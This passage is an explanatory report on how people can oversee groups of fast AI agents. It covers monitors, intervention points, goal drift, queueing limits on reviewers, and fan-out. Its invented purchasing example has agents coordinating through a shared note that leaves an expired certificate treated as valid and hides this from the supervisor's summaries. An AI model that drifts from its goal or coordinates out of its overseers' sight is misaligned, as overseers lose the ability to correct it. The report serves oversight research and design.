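# Human oversight of groups of AI agents that act faster than people can review

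## What does it mean to oversee a group of AI agents?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching it, judging what it does, and changing or stopping it when necessary. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it plans, uses tools to act, and observes the result. Companies use agents to write software, do research and answer customers' queries, and some now run them in groups whose members pass work to one another with no person in between. The supervisor of a group has more to read and less time to read it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that a failure can spread through a group faster than a person can intervene.

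### From one agent to a group

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Reid and colleagues describe two layers of software that turn it into an agent. The harness runs a loop in which it converts the model's output into actions, such as a web search or a payment, and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold supplies the tools and sometimes a memory or a planning module. Developers can also build approval checkpoints into the harness, so how far an agent may act alone depends partly on an ordinary software setting. A chatbot that answers a question once and stops has no loop and does not count as an agent. This report uses verbs such as "plan" and "decide" as shorthand for patterns of behaviour, without claiming that the model thinks as a person does.

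Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they exchange messages, share files or delegate work to one another. Ten copies of an agent working on ten unrelated documents are not a system, but they become one if they all read and write the same document, because what one does can then depend on what another did earlier.

Such systems are commonly organized in a few ways. In one, an agent called an orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and collects their results. Commercial coding tools do this when they start several worker agents on parts of a programming job. In a pipeline, the agents work in stages, and each passes its result to the next. Passing a task, result or instruction from one agent to another is called a handoff. A customer-service pipeline might begin with an agent that reads the query and hands it to a specialist. Reid and colleagues found that often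 only one agent is active at a time in systems of this type. Agents can also work as peers, with a shared folder or message channel and none of them in charge. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic gave an open-ended research problem to nine agents running its model Claude in parallel. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum.

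How a group of agents is organized affects where a supervisor can usefully look. In a pipeline, a person can inspect what each agent passes to the next. An orchestrator's instructions show how it divided the work, though its summary of the results may leave out what a sub-agent did to get them. Among peers, there is no obvious point to inspect, since one agent's post may change what the others do next.

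Checking every agent separately is also not enough. Forty agents that may each spend up to £5,000 can together spend £200,000 in a morning, or make a company dependent on a single supplier, without any of them breaking a rule. Reid and colleagues make this point when they write that failures in these systems do not decompose across individual agents. Their definition of oversight therefore requires that the people responsible be able to see and interpret the agents' activity, and to intervene in it.

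### A purchasing example

An invented company will serve as a running example. It runs 40 purchasing agents under an orchestrator. Management has given the system one goal: "buy from the cheapest supplier that meets our safety standard". The orchestrator divides the day's shopping list among the agents, which look up suppliers, compare offers and place orders. They share a supplier file that holds prices, safety certificates and notes.

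Each agent takes 30 consequential actions an hour, so the group takes 1,200, or one every three seconds. A consequential action commits the company to something or changes what the other agents rely on, such as placing an order, accepting a quotation, releasing a payment or marking a supplier as approved. Reading a catalogue does not count. A small team of employees supervises the system and has the authority to refuse, cancel or halt any of its actions.

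The case is deliberately easy in one respect, because a single company owns every agent and its team can in principle read every record and switch anything off. If the suppliers answered with their own sales agents, the team could not inspect or stop some of the relevant behaviour.

### Before, during and after

A person can act on an agent's work at three times.

The earliest point at which a person can oversee an agent's action is before it happens. The agent's software shows a person an approval prompt, such as "Order 400 pairs of gloves from this supplier at this price?", and holds the order until the person answers. People call this having a human *in the loop*, because the agent's cycle of planning and acting cannot continue past that step without the human's decision.

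Alternatively, the agents go ahead while a person watches, perhaps on a screen that shows orders as they go out and has a button to pause one agent or all of them. This is a human *on the loop*. If the supervisor leaves the room, all the orders still go through, whereas they would stop with a human in the loop.

Oversight also includes review after the event, in which someone reads the records, checks a sample of orders against the safety standard, and cancels or corrects what went wrong. This review is more useful when actions can be reversed. The company can cancel an order for gloves that the supplier has not yet dispatched, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

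People use the two phrases loosely, and a claim that there is "a human in the loop" often doesn't specify what the human does. One example comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Anthropic applies to its own research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the top level is work that AI does with no human in the loop. One level below, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt "while a human supervises". Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that lower level in August 2026. That description covers both a supervisor who approves each step and one who reads the result days later.

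A more exact measure is the review cycle, the time from an agent's action to a person's informed decision about it. Suppose a purchasing agent places an order at 10:00. At 14:00 a supervisor opens the record and finds that the supplier's certificate has expired, and at 14:20 she cancels the order. The review cycle is four hours and twenty minutes, during which the group takes another 5,200 consequential actions. If an action needs approval first, the cycle starts with the request and measures how long the agent waits. A supervisor who clicks "approve" after two seconds without looking at the certificate has not completed a review, because the decision was not informed. There is some interest in publishing such figures. Anthropic made the oversight of agents one of the three subjects of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Engadget's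 *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the proposed measures include how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags an agent's behaviour.

In such a review, the supervisor reads the trace, which is the stored record of an agent's messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The reasoning text is the agent's chain of thought, which a model writes before it answers or acts. A plan may appear there before the agent carries it out, and Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report recommends monitoring the chain of thought for this reason. But the model produces this text, so a reader cannot treat it as a direct view of the computation behind the action.

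Since nobody can read every trace, companies use monitors. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks agents' actions or traces and raises alerts. It is only useful with an intervention point, which is a place in a workflow where a person or a program can hold, refuse, stop or undo an action. In the purchasing system, one such point is the moment before a payment leaves the bank. Anthropic's internal arrangement uses software to check actions before they happen, and people mostly review them afterwards. Mint reports that one monitor checks every agent action before execution, usually within seconds. A second system examines the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

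### Drift, badly stated goals and mistakes

Oversight has to catch several problems that can look alike in a list of orders. One of them, goal drift, is a central worry about groups of fast agents.

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal people gave it without being instructed to. For example, a purchasing agent has drifted if it starts by rejecting every supplier without a valid safety certificate but, thousands of orders later, accepts any supplier that promises to get one.

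A badly stated goal is a different problem. Suppose the company's safety standard covers the gloves but not the chemicals in their packaging. An agent that buys cheap gloves in hazardous packaging is following its instruction, and has been since its first order. The remedy is for management to rewrite that instruction.

A plain mistake is not drift either. An agent that reads the price of a box of ten as the price of a single pair will pick the wrong supplier while still pursuing the cheapest safe one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real case made up largely of such errors. Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. The agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked, and ended the month with a loss. Anthropic later used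 improved models and added a second agent as "CEO". Results in Anthropic's own offices got much better, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

Selling below cost is incompetence at making a profit, and an agent can do it while still trying to make one. The discounts are harder to classify. After a month, an agent that gives in to one customer after another may be hard to distinguish from one whose working goal has become pleasing customers.

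In the purchasing example, a single order from an unsafe supplier could come from any of these causes. To tell which, the supervisor needs to compare the agent's current choices with its earlier ones and with the instruction it received. If the agent misread a price, correcting that order and others like it may be enough. If the cause is drift, somebody has to work out when it began, because every order since then is in doubt.

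### The present scale

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not the time the agent spends on it, but people often misread it. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria that a program can score. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the result as "at least" 16 hours, but incorrectly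 describes it as how long the model could work.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A supervisor who leaves an agent working for an afternoon may therefore return to find as much work to check as an expert would produce in two working days.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal relies on reporting by The Information, so these figures are third-hand and deserve some caution. The update also found that models were weak at work that calls for judgment. When METR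 had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Success rates on everyday work are lower than the horizon might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These are the company's own estimates about its staff's work. They imply that more than half of such tasks come back unfinished or wrong, which a person then has to notice.

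The number of agents has grown along with the length of their tasks. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic's monitor processed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or upwards of 21,000 in all. If all of those decisions came from that platform, each running agent averaged around 45 an hour, day and night. The monitor checks every action, so the count includes trivial steps, and the 30,000 agents are a total across many users' jobs, not one connected group. Outside the AI companies, Reid and colleagues found from talks with industry in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but seldom connected them by design, with coding the main exception.

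Srikumar and Nguyen also write that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. At OpenAI, a single researcher now often supervises several agents at once. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents simultaneously, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. Agent work had reached 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of activity for each day the researcher had to review it.

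## Why might human supervision become a formality?

The team that supervises the purchasing agents can refuse, cancel or halt anything they do. It could keep all of that authority and still lose its influence over what the company buys. Writers on AI governance have made this argument in several forms, and it is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. The agents act faster than people can judge what they do.
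2. The agents settle much of what matters among themselves, through messages and shared files, while the supervisor's screen shows single actions.
3. The system itself selects or summarises what the supervisor sees.
4. The supervisor's legal authority stays the same.

The conclusion is that the supervisor's control becomes nominal while the procedure still looks intact.

Suppose one purchasing agent writes in the shared supplier file that a glove maker's certificate is up for renewal and that the others should treat it as valid. The other agents read the note and start buying from the glove maker. The orchestrator's hourly summary lists several hundred orders, all from approved suppliers. A supervisor opens three of them and sees low prices and approved suppliers. She could have stopped everything, and the orders will be recorded as reviewed by a person, but she never saw the note about the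 certificate.

A supervisor can lose control of AI agents because of their speed, hidden coordination and selective reporting. Nobody notices because her formal authority hasn't changed. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive who sets a strategy that an AI system carries out through thousands of small decisions no human reviews. The paper says the executive's authority "becomes nominal in practice, even if formally retained".

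The same paper draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, in which Norbert Wiener showed that control gets worse when observation and response are delayed. It also cites W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, interpreting it to mean that a regulator must match the complexity and speed of what it regulates. Ashby's law is actually about variety, meaning that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. The law doesn't require the regulator to be a person, which matters when considering automated checks.

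### Bohr's category error

In *Coordination transparency* (*AI and Society*, 2026), Jeremiah Bohr focuses mainly on interactions between agents. He argues that governance frameworks designed for human decisions fail when consequential outcomes come from coordination among machines. He calls the result "governance illusions", where an interface makes people appear to be in control even though they can't effectively intervene in that coordination.

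Bohr attributes these illusions to a category error, the mistake of treating something as if it belonged to a different kind, as when a visitor tours every college in Oxford and then asks where the university is. He argues that existing frameworks apply human-centred tools to a distributed process. These tools are meant for questioning a decision-maker or explaining an output, but in the glove case no single agent decided that the company would buy uncertified gloves. Bohr starts from a "sociomaterial" view of agency, in which the power to bring something about lies in an arrangement of people, software and infrastructure. He therefore thinks that better screens for a central human controller do not solve the problem.

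He proposes four remedies, all aimed at the exchanges between agents. In the purchasing company, interaction logging would record the note about the certificate, which agent wrote it and which agents read it. Live coordination monitoring would show that thirty agents had switched to the same supplier within ten minutes. An intervention hook would let the team freeze the supplier file or reverse the note, whereas today it can only refuse individual orders. Boundary conditions would set in advance what the agents may settle among themselves, for example by barring them from changing a certificate's status.

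OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the article, reports a case from it in which German petrol stations' margins rose by 15% on average when they adopted pricing software, but only where every local station had adopted it. An auditor who examined one station's prices would have missed the effect. The finding is a correlation from a market of separate sellers, so it is better evidence for the general point about interaction than for any claim about a single company's agents.

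"Category error" is too strong a term for some of the tools Bohr criticises. Inspecting a single order is a sensible way to find a misread price, although it may reveal nothing about the note that thirty agents relied on. His remedies also leave the problem of speed largely unsolved. Live monitoring gives the supervisor better information but no more time to review it, so a hook that waits for her decision may act too late. If software triggers the hook instead, people have to supervise that software. There is also little agreement on what she should see. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a study of early adopters who build multi-agent systems, describes transparency in these systems as still "under-defined".

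### What effective oversight requires

To judge whether human supervision has become a formality, we need to know what effective supervision is. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and concludes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

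- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option is still a real one, so the purchasing team has causal power even if its only remedy is to halt all 40 agents.
- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would do. The knowledge need not be perfect.
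- **Self-control** is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. They summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Oversight can therefore gradually become a formality.

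*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an earlier account developed for the debate on autonomous weapons, argues that having a human in the loop is not enough. The person may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, or may only push a button when a light comes on. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

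The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. Good results so far do not prove that a system meets this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a purchasing agent could avoid unsafe suppliers only because they happened to be expensive.

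Their second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases where responsibility is traced back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

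Both accounts borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who analysed what a person needs to be responsible for an action. Sterz and colleagues assess the person on duty, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement, including its designers and the people who wrote its rules. If the purchasing agents reliably followed the safety standard, and an engineer understood the agents and accepted responsibility, the company could have meaningful control over them even while the supervisor on shift was asleep, though she would not be an effective overseer.

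The accounts also differ when the person in charge has bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control of it and is therefore culpable. She fails the other account's test of fitting intentions.

### What each premise takes away

| Premise | Conditions of Sterz and colleagues | Conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
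|---|---|---|
| Agents act faster than people can judge | Removes epistemic access, and causal power too if the action is final before anyone decides | Removes neither directly, since people can come to understand a system before it starts |
| Agents settle matters among themselves | Removes epistemic access, and causal power if the supervisor can refuse an order but cannot correct the shared file | Weakens tracking if agents follow one another's notes instead of the company's reasons, and tracing if nobody understands the group |
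| The system selects what the supervisor sees | Removes epistemic access | Weakens tracing if people know the system only through its own reports |
| Legal authority stays the same | Removes none | Removes neither, but someone may have to answer for a system she does not understand |

Supervision becomes a formality mainly because the supervisor loses knowledge. The argument doesn't depend on her being lazy or careless, so it applies to conscientious people as well. Her attention and motives may still suffer over time. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias becomes more likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. A long run without mishap can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". An overseer who must explain every override in a report may also let doubtful outputs pass. *Design Considerations for Human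 Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and suggests that designers can strengthen intentions by making the work motivating, although they may not be able to stop someone with ill intent.

People who have authority but no real choice also seem to see their own part in an outcome differently. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. These perceptions may not match the participants' actual influence, but they still matter for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a strict legal duty is not enough if the people who bear it do not regard the system's actions as their own.

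### Which premises depend on design?

The company partly controls how fast its agents act. It could hold every payment above £1,000 until someone approves it, or make all the agents work more slowly. Sterz and colleagues list slowing a system's output among the adaptations that can help an overseer. The obstacle is that either measure would delay purchases, and the company bought fast agents so that it could buy quickly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a similar warning from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment people consider acceptable.

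The premise that agents coordinate out of the supervisor's sight depends partly on how they behave and partly on how the system is designed. How much agents decide among themselves has to be observed in each deployment, and it depends partly on how the company has connected them. Developers can show the supervisor the agents' messages, but it is harder to know whether she can understand them.

Some selection is unavoidable when a group takes an action every three seconds. Sterz and colleagues even consider it helpful, giving the example of a hiring tool that sets aside obviously fair evaluations so that the overseer can concentrate on the rest. But if the orchestrator makes the selection by summarising its own group's work, the supervisor depends on the system she is meant to check. A separate program could instead compare each order with the certifier's own register, and she could draw a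 few orders at random so that the agents can't influence which ones she reads.

The premise about legal authority describes current law, which legislators can change. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on an unstated assumption that AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that its oversight duties are poorly suited to agents designed to run largely without people. If they are right, the law will continue to designate a human supervisor in cases where that person has little real role.

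A company could therefore use fast agents and still avoid much of the trouble. The premises describe a common and cheap way to build such a system, but other designs are possible.

### Supervising limits instead of actions

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people can control a system only by judging its actions one at a time. Writers on autonomous weapons have argued over this for years. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, holds that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda disagrees. He thinks commanders can keep control through NATO's targeting procedures, by planning the operation and choosing the means beforehand. In his view, commanders who follow those procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and if they send it elsewhere, responsibility for what it does traces back to that decision.

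Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since they think control does not require a person to be close to the action in time or space. They are much less confident about how this would work in practice. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to consider, among other things, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could deactivate it at once. She may be unable to assess all this, even if a procedure requires her to.

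If the team applied Roorda's position to purchasing, it would supervise limits and outcomes. The bank could refuse payments to any supplier missing from the certifier's register, cap the group's total daily spending, and hold the first payment to a new supplier for 24 hours. The team could take a week to decide on these rules and then check deliveries and bank statements each month. This arrangement answers much of the original argument, because the bank applies the rules as fast as the agents act, the cap applies no matter what the agents tell one another, and the bank's records don't depend on the orchestrator's summary.

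*Delegation Without Living Governance* objects that people writing a rule in 2024 cannot anticipate what an agent will decide in 2026. That is a good objection to a list of forbidden decisions, but a spending cap works even if nobody predicts what the agents will try to buy. The main weakness of limits is that some requirements are hard to state. An agent can use a certified supplier, pay a permitted price, and still buy gloves in hazardous packaging or place a series of orders that leaves the company dependent on one manufacturer. Checks on outcomes can catch these cases if the harm is visible and the company can still undo it. Limits and outcome checks therefore protect least against harms that nobody thought to prohibit and nobody can reverse. Asaro's demand for a human decision each time remains reasonable for actions that might cause such harms.

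Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, support the case for limits in a more general way. They write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for the systems' consequential capabilities at time t and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this does not prove control inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have a margin to spare. An unchanged gap may equally describe an arrangement that was unsafe all along. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula cannot yield a threshold. Their advice is to examine which actions a system may take, what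 those could lead to, and how well authorization, monitoring and intervention work. On this view, bounded permissions and automated checks can keep a fast system assessable even though no one reads most of what it does.

Someone must still check the automated checks, and some are harder to check than others. An engineer can read the rule behind a spending cap in a minute and test it with an order that is one pound over the limit. An AI monitor that reads the agents' messages for signs of trouble raises the same worries as the agents themselves, because it also works faster than people can review and people see only what it flags. The team can plant orders with expired certificates and count how many the monitor stops. This test is useful, but it covers only the failures that somebody thought to plant.

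Van den Hoven's earlier work on pilots suggests who should do this checking, and when. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer by default to the aircraft's collision avoidance system, though they can override it. They cannot study the system while another aircraft approaches, so they have a duty to check before the flight, themselves or through an inspector, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. The cockpit's designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult.

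Human supervision breaks down when the people who know a system's limits are not the people responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' concern, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. In the purchasing company, the engineers might know that the monitor cannot recognise a forged certificate but assume that the purchasing team checks certificates. The team, knowing it is responsible for every order, might assume that the monitor checks the certificates. A forged certificate would then get through even though the supervisor had full authority to stop it.

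## How many agents can one person follow, and can interfaces raise the number?

Nobody at the purchasing company can read everything its agents do. If checking one consequential action takes three minutes, checking the group's 1,200 actions an hour would take 60 reviewers, and checking a single agent's would take one and a half. Agents also write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (fragments of words) a second for coding agents, compared with about five for an adult reader.

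If software sends 5% of the 1,200 hourly actions to the team and lets the other 1,140 go ahead, the team receives 60 cases an hour. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case can finish 20 an hour, so the work fully occupies three reviewers.

### Why a full queue keeps growing

Three reviewers could keep up if a case arrived exactly once a minute and always took exactly three minutes. Real cases arrive irregularly, and some take longer than others. Reviewers sit idle in quiet spells and can't use that time later, when several cases arrive together. The team has no spare time to catch up, so the average queue keeps growing. It grows faster when cases arrive above capacity. At 70 cases an hour, three reviewers fall ten behind every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait about 80 minutes.

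A fourth reviewer raises capacity to 80 cases an hour. The standard way to work out the wait is a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive in an hour, μ the number one reviewer can finish in an hour, and c the number of reviewers. The load, a = λ/μ, is the number of reviewers the work would fully occupy. The probability that a new case finds everyone busy is

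P = B / (S + B),

where S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! and B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a). The mean wait in hours is

W = P / (cμ − λ).

At 60 cases an hour, a = 60/20 = 3 and c = 4. This gives S = 1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 13 and B = (81/24) × 4 = 13.5, so P = 13.5/26.5, or about 51%. The team can finish 80 cases an hour and receives 60, so W = 0.51/(80 − 60) hours, or about 1.5 minutes.

If the company adds 12 agents to its 40, cases rise to 78 an hour and a rises to 3.9. S becomes 22.4, and B rises to 385.6 because c − a falls to 0.1. About 95% of cases have to wait. The team has spare capacity for only two cases an hour, so W = 0.945/2 hours, or about 28 minutes. The same formula gives the other values below.

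| Reviewers | Minutes per case | Cases an hour | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 60 | 51% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 70 | 74% | 4.4 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 78 | 95% | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | 78 | 52% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 2.5 | 78 | 62% | 2.1 minutes |

When the work rises by 30%, from 60 cases an hour to 78, the wait becomes almost 19 times as long. If the agents don't stop for the review, at 60 cases an hour they take about 90 more actions between a flagged action and the decision about it, and at 78 they take more than 800. Adding a fifth reviewer or spending half a minute less on each case removes most of the delay, but the wait falls just as much if reviewers save that half minute by reading less carefully.

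Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently and that reviewers never tire. When agents share a supplier file, their cases are not independent. If thirty of them rely on the same false note and the software flags thirty orders at once, four reviewers need more than 20 minutes to clear them, even on a quiet day.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots met a similar problem two decades ago, when they asked how many machines one operator could run. They call the answer *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she then needs to put it right. While one robot runs unattended she can attend to others, so

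fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) illustrates this with a robot whose neglect time is long enough for three interactions. The operator can attend to three other robots before the first needs her again, so she can handle four in all.

If a supervisor can leave a purchasing agent for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes to check it, her fan-out is 27/3 + 1 = 10. Each agent takes up a tenth of her time, so four supervisors could cover all 40.

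Measured values are often lower than that. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue, calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which used simulated robots, the benefit of adding more robots levelled off at about eight. That plateau depends heavily on the task. Software developers who run several AI agents at once seem to settle in the same range. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, eight of whom usually had three sessions open. The most each had run at once was between three and eight, except for one developer who could hand small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

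The formula gives an upper limit, and people fall short of it for several reasons. Crandall and colleagues point out that an operator who returns to a robot needs time to work out what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling while she does. Olsen and Goodrich add that she has to remember the state of every robot, so interaction takes more effort as the number grows. She may also misjudge how long a robot can operate alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the actual time from the operator's estimate. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and a wider gap between the two times puts the team further below the limit.

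### How long is it safe to look away?

Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits for instructions. Neglecting it wastes time but does little damage. But a purchasing agent that relies on an expired certificate keeps placing orders at the usual rate and at good prices, so its measured performance may not fall. A robot can also seem to perform well while in trouble, such as when it approaches its target quickly but is heading into a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed such trouble before the robot did.

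For oversight, the safe neglect time is the time until an agent can cause irreversible harm. If payments leave the bank six minutes after an order, a supervisor who needs three minutes per agent can cover 6/3 + 1 = 3 agents, and the company needs 14 supervisors. If the bank holds each payment for an hour, the same supervisor can cover 21 agents, and the company needs only two supervisors. If payments leave at once, the safe neglect time is zero, and the supervisor can cover only one agent.

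The result for the one-hour hold is too optimistic, because an agent takes 30 actions in an hour and a supervisor who spends three minutes reviewing them has six seconds for each. An operator redirecting a robot mainly needs to know where it is now, but a reviewer may need to know everything the agent has done since she last looked, so her interaction time grows with the neglect time. If she reviews 5% of the actions for three minutes each, each agent takes 4.5 minutes an hour and she can cover about 13 agents, however long the bank holds the money. This matches the earlier calculation, in which 40 agents fully occupied three reviewers. The hold allows time to reverse a mistake, but it increases fan-out only when a quick check is enough, such as comparing held payments with the certifier's register.

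Under both formulas, one person could follow more agents if the agents were slower. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its operator can leave it alone for longer, but it also reaches its destination later.

Crandall and colleagues derive their limit for robots whose performance does not depend on one another. But the purchasing agents all read the same supplier file, so one false note can affect the whole group within minutes. A supervisor who visits the agents in turn might not reach the one that wrote the note until last. For this kind of fault, the whole group's safe neglect time ends when the first of the 40 agents makes a payment that the company can't recover.

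### Review at a company that doubled its output

In the formula, cases wait until someone reviews them, but in a real company work can also bypass the reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company where this happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

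By April 2026 the company had labelled about 90% of all pull requests as created by AI. The average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The number of developers had also grown, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The amount of careful review each person did seems to have stayed nearly fixed, while silent approvals and software handled the rest.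 The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so about nine times as many had no human reviewer.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed low, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The AI label may also appear more often on safer changes.

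The study has other limits. Because developers chose when to start using AI, He and colleagues take a more cautious figure as their main estimate of its effect, a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use in April 2026. Some of their alternative methods give much smaller values. Pull requests are also only a proxy for productivity. These doubts matter less for the review figures, since the review load doubled whatever the cause. The case may not be typical, because the company had set no limit on spending for AI tools and was unusually keen on them. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

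### What interfaces can change

An interface can help a supervisor by shortening the time each case takes, reducing the number of cases they receive, or putting urgent cases first. Each design also hides something from the supervisor.

| Interface | What it improves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an agent's work | Review time | A missing detail, or a false statement copied from the trace |
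| Interaction graph, which shows how information moves between agents | Time to follow a fault through the group | Whether the information is true |
| Searchable traces | Review time, once somebody suspects a problem | Anything nobody thinks to search for |
| Ranked queue | Wait for the cases at the top | Harmful cases with a low rank |
| Control-room display of all agents | Time lost in switching, and in noticing that an agent needs help | Mistakes by an agent whose status looks normal |

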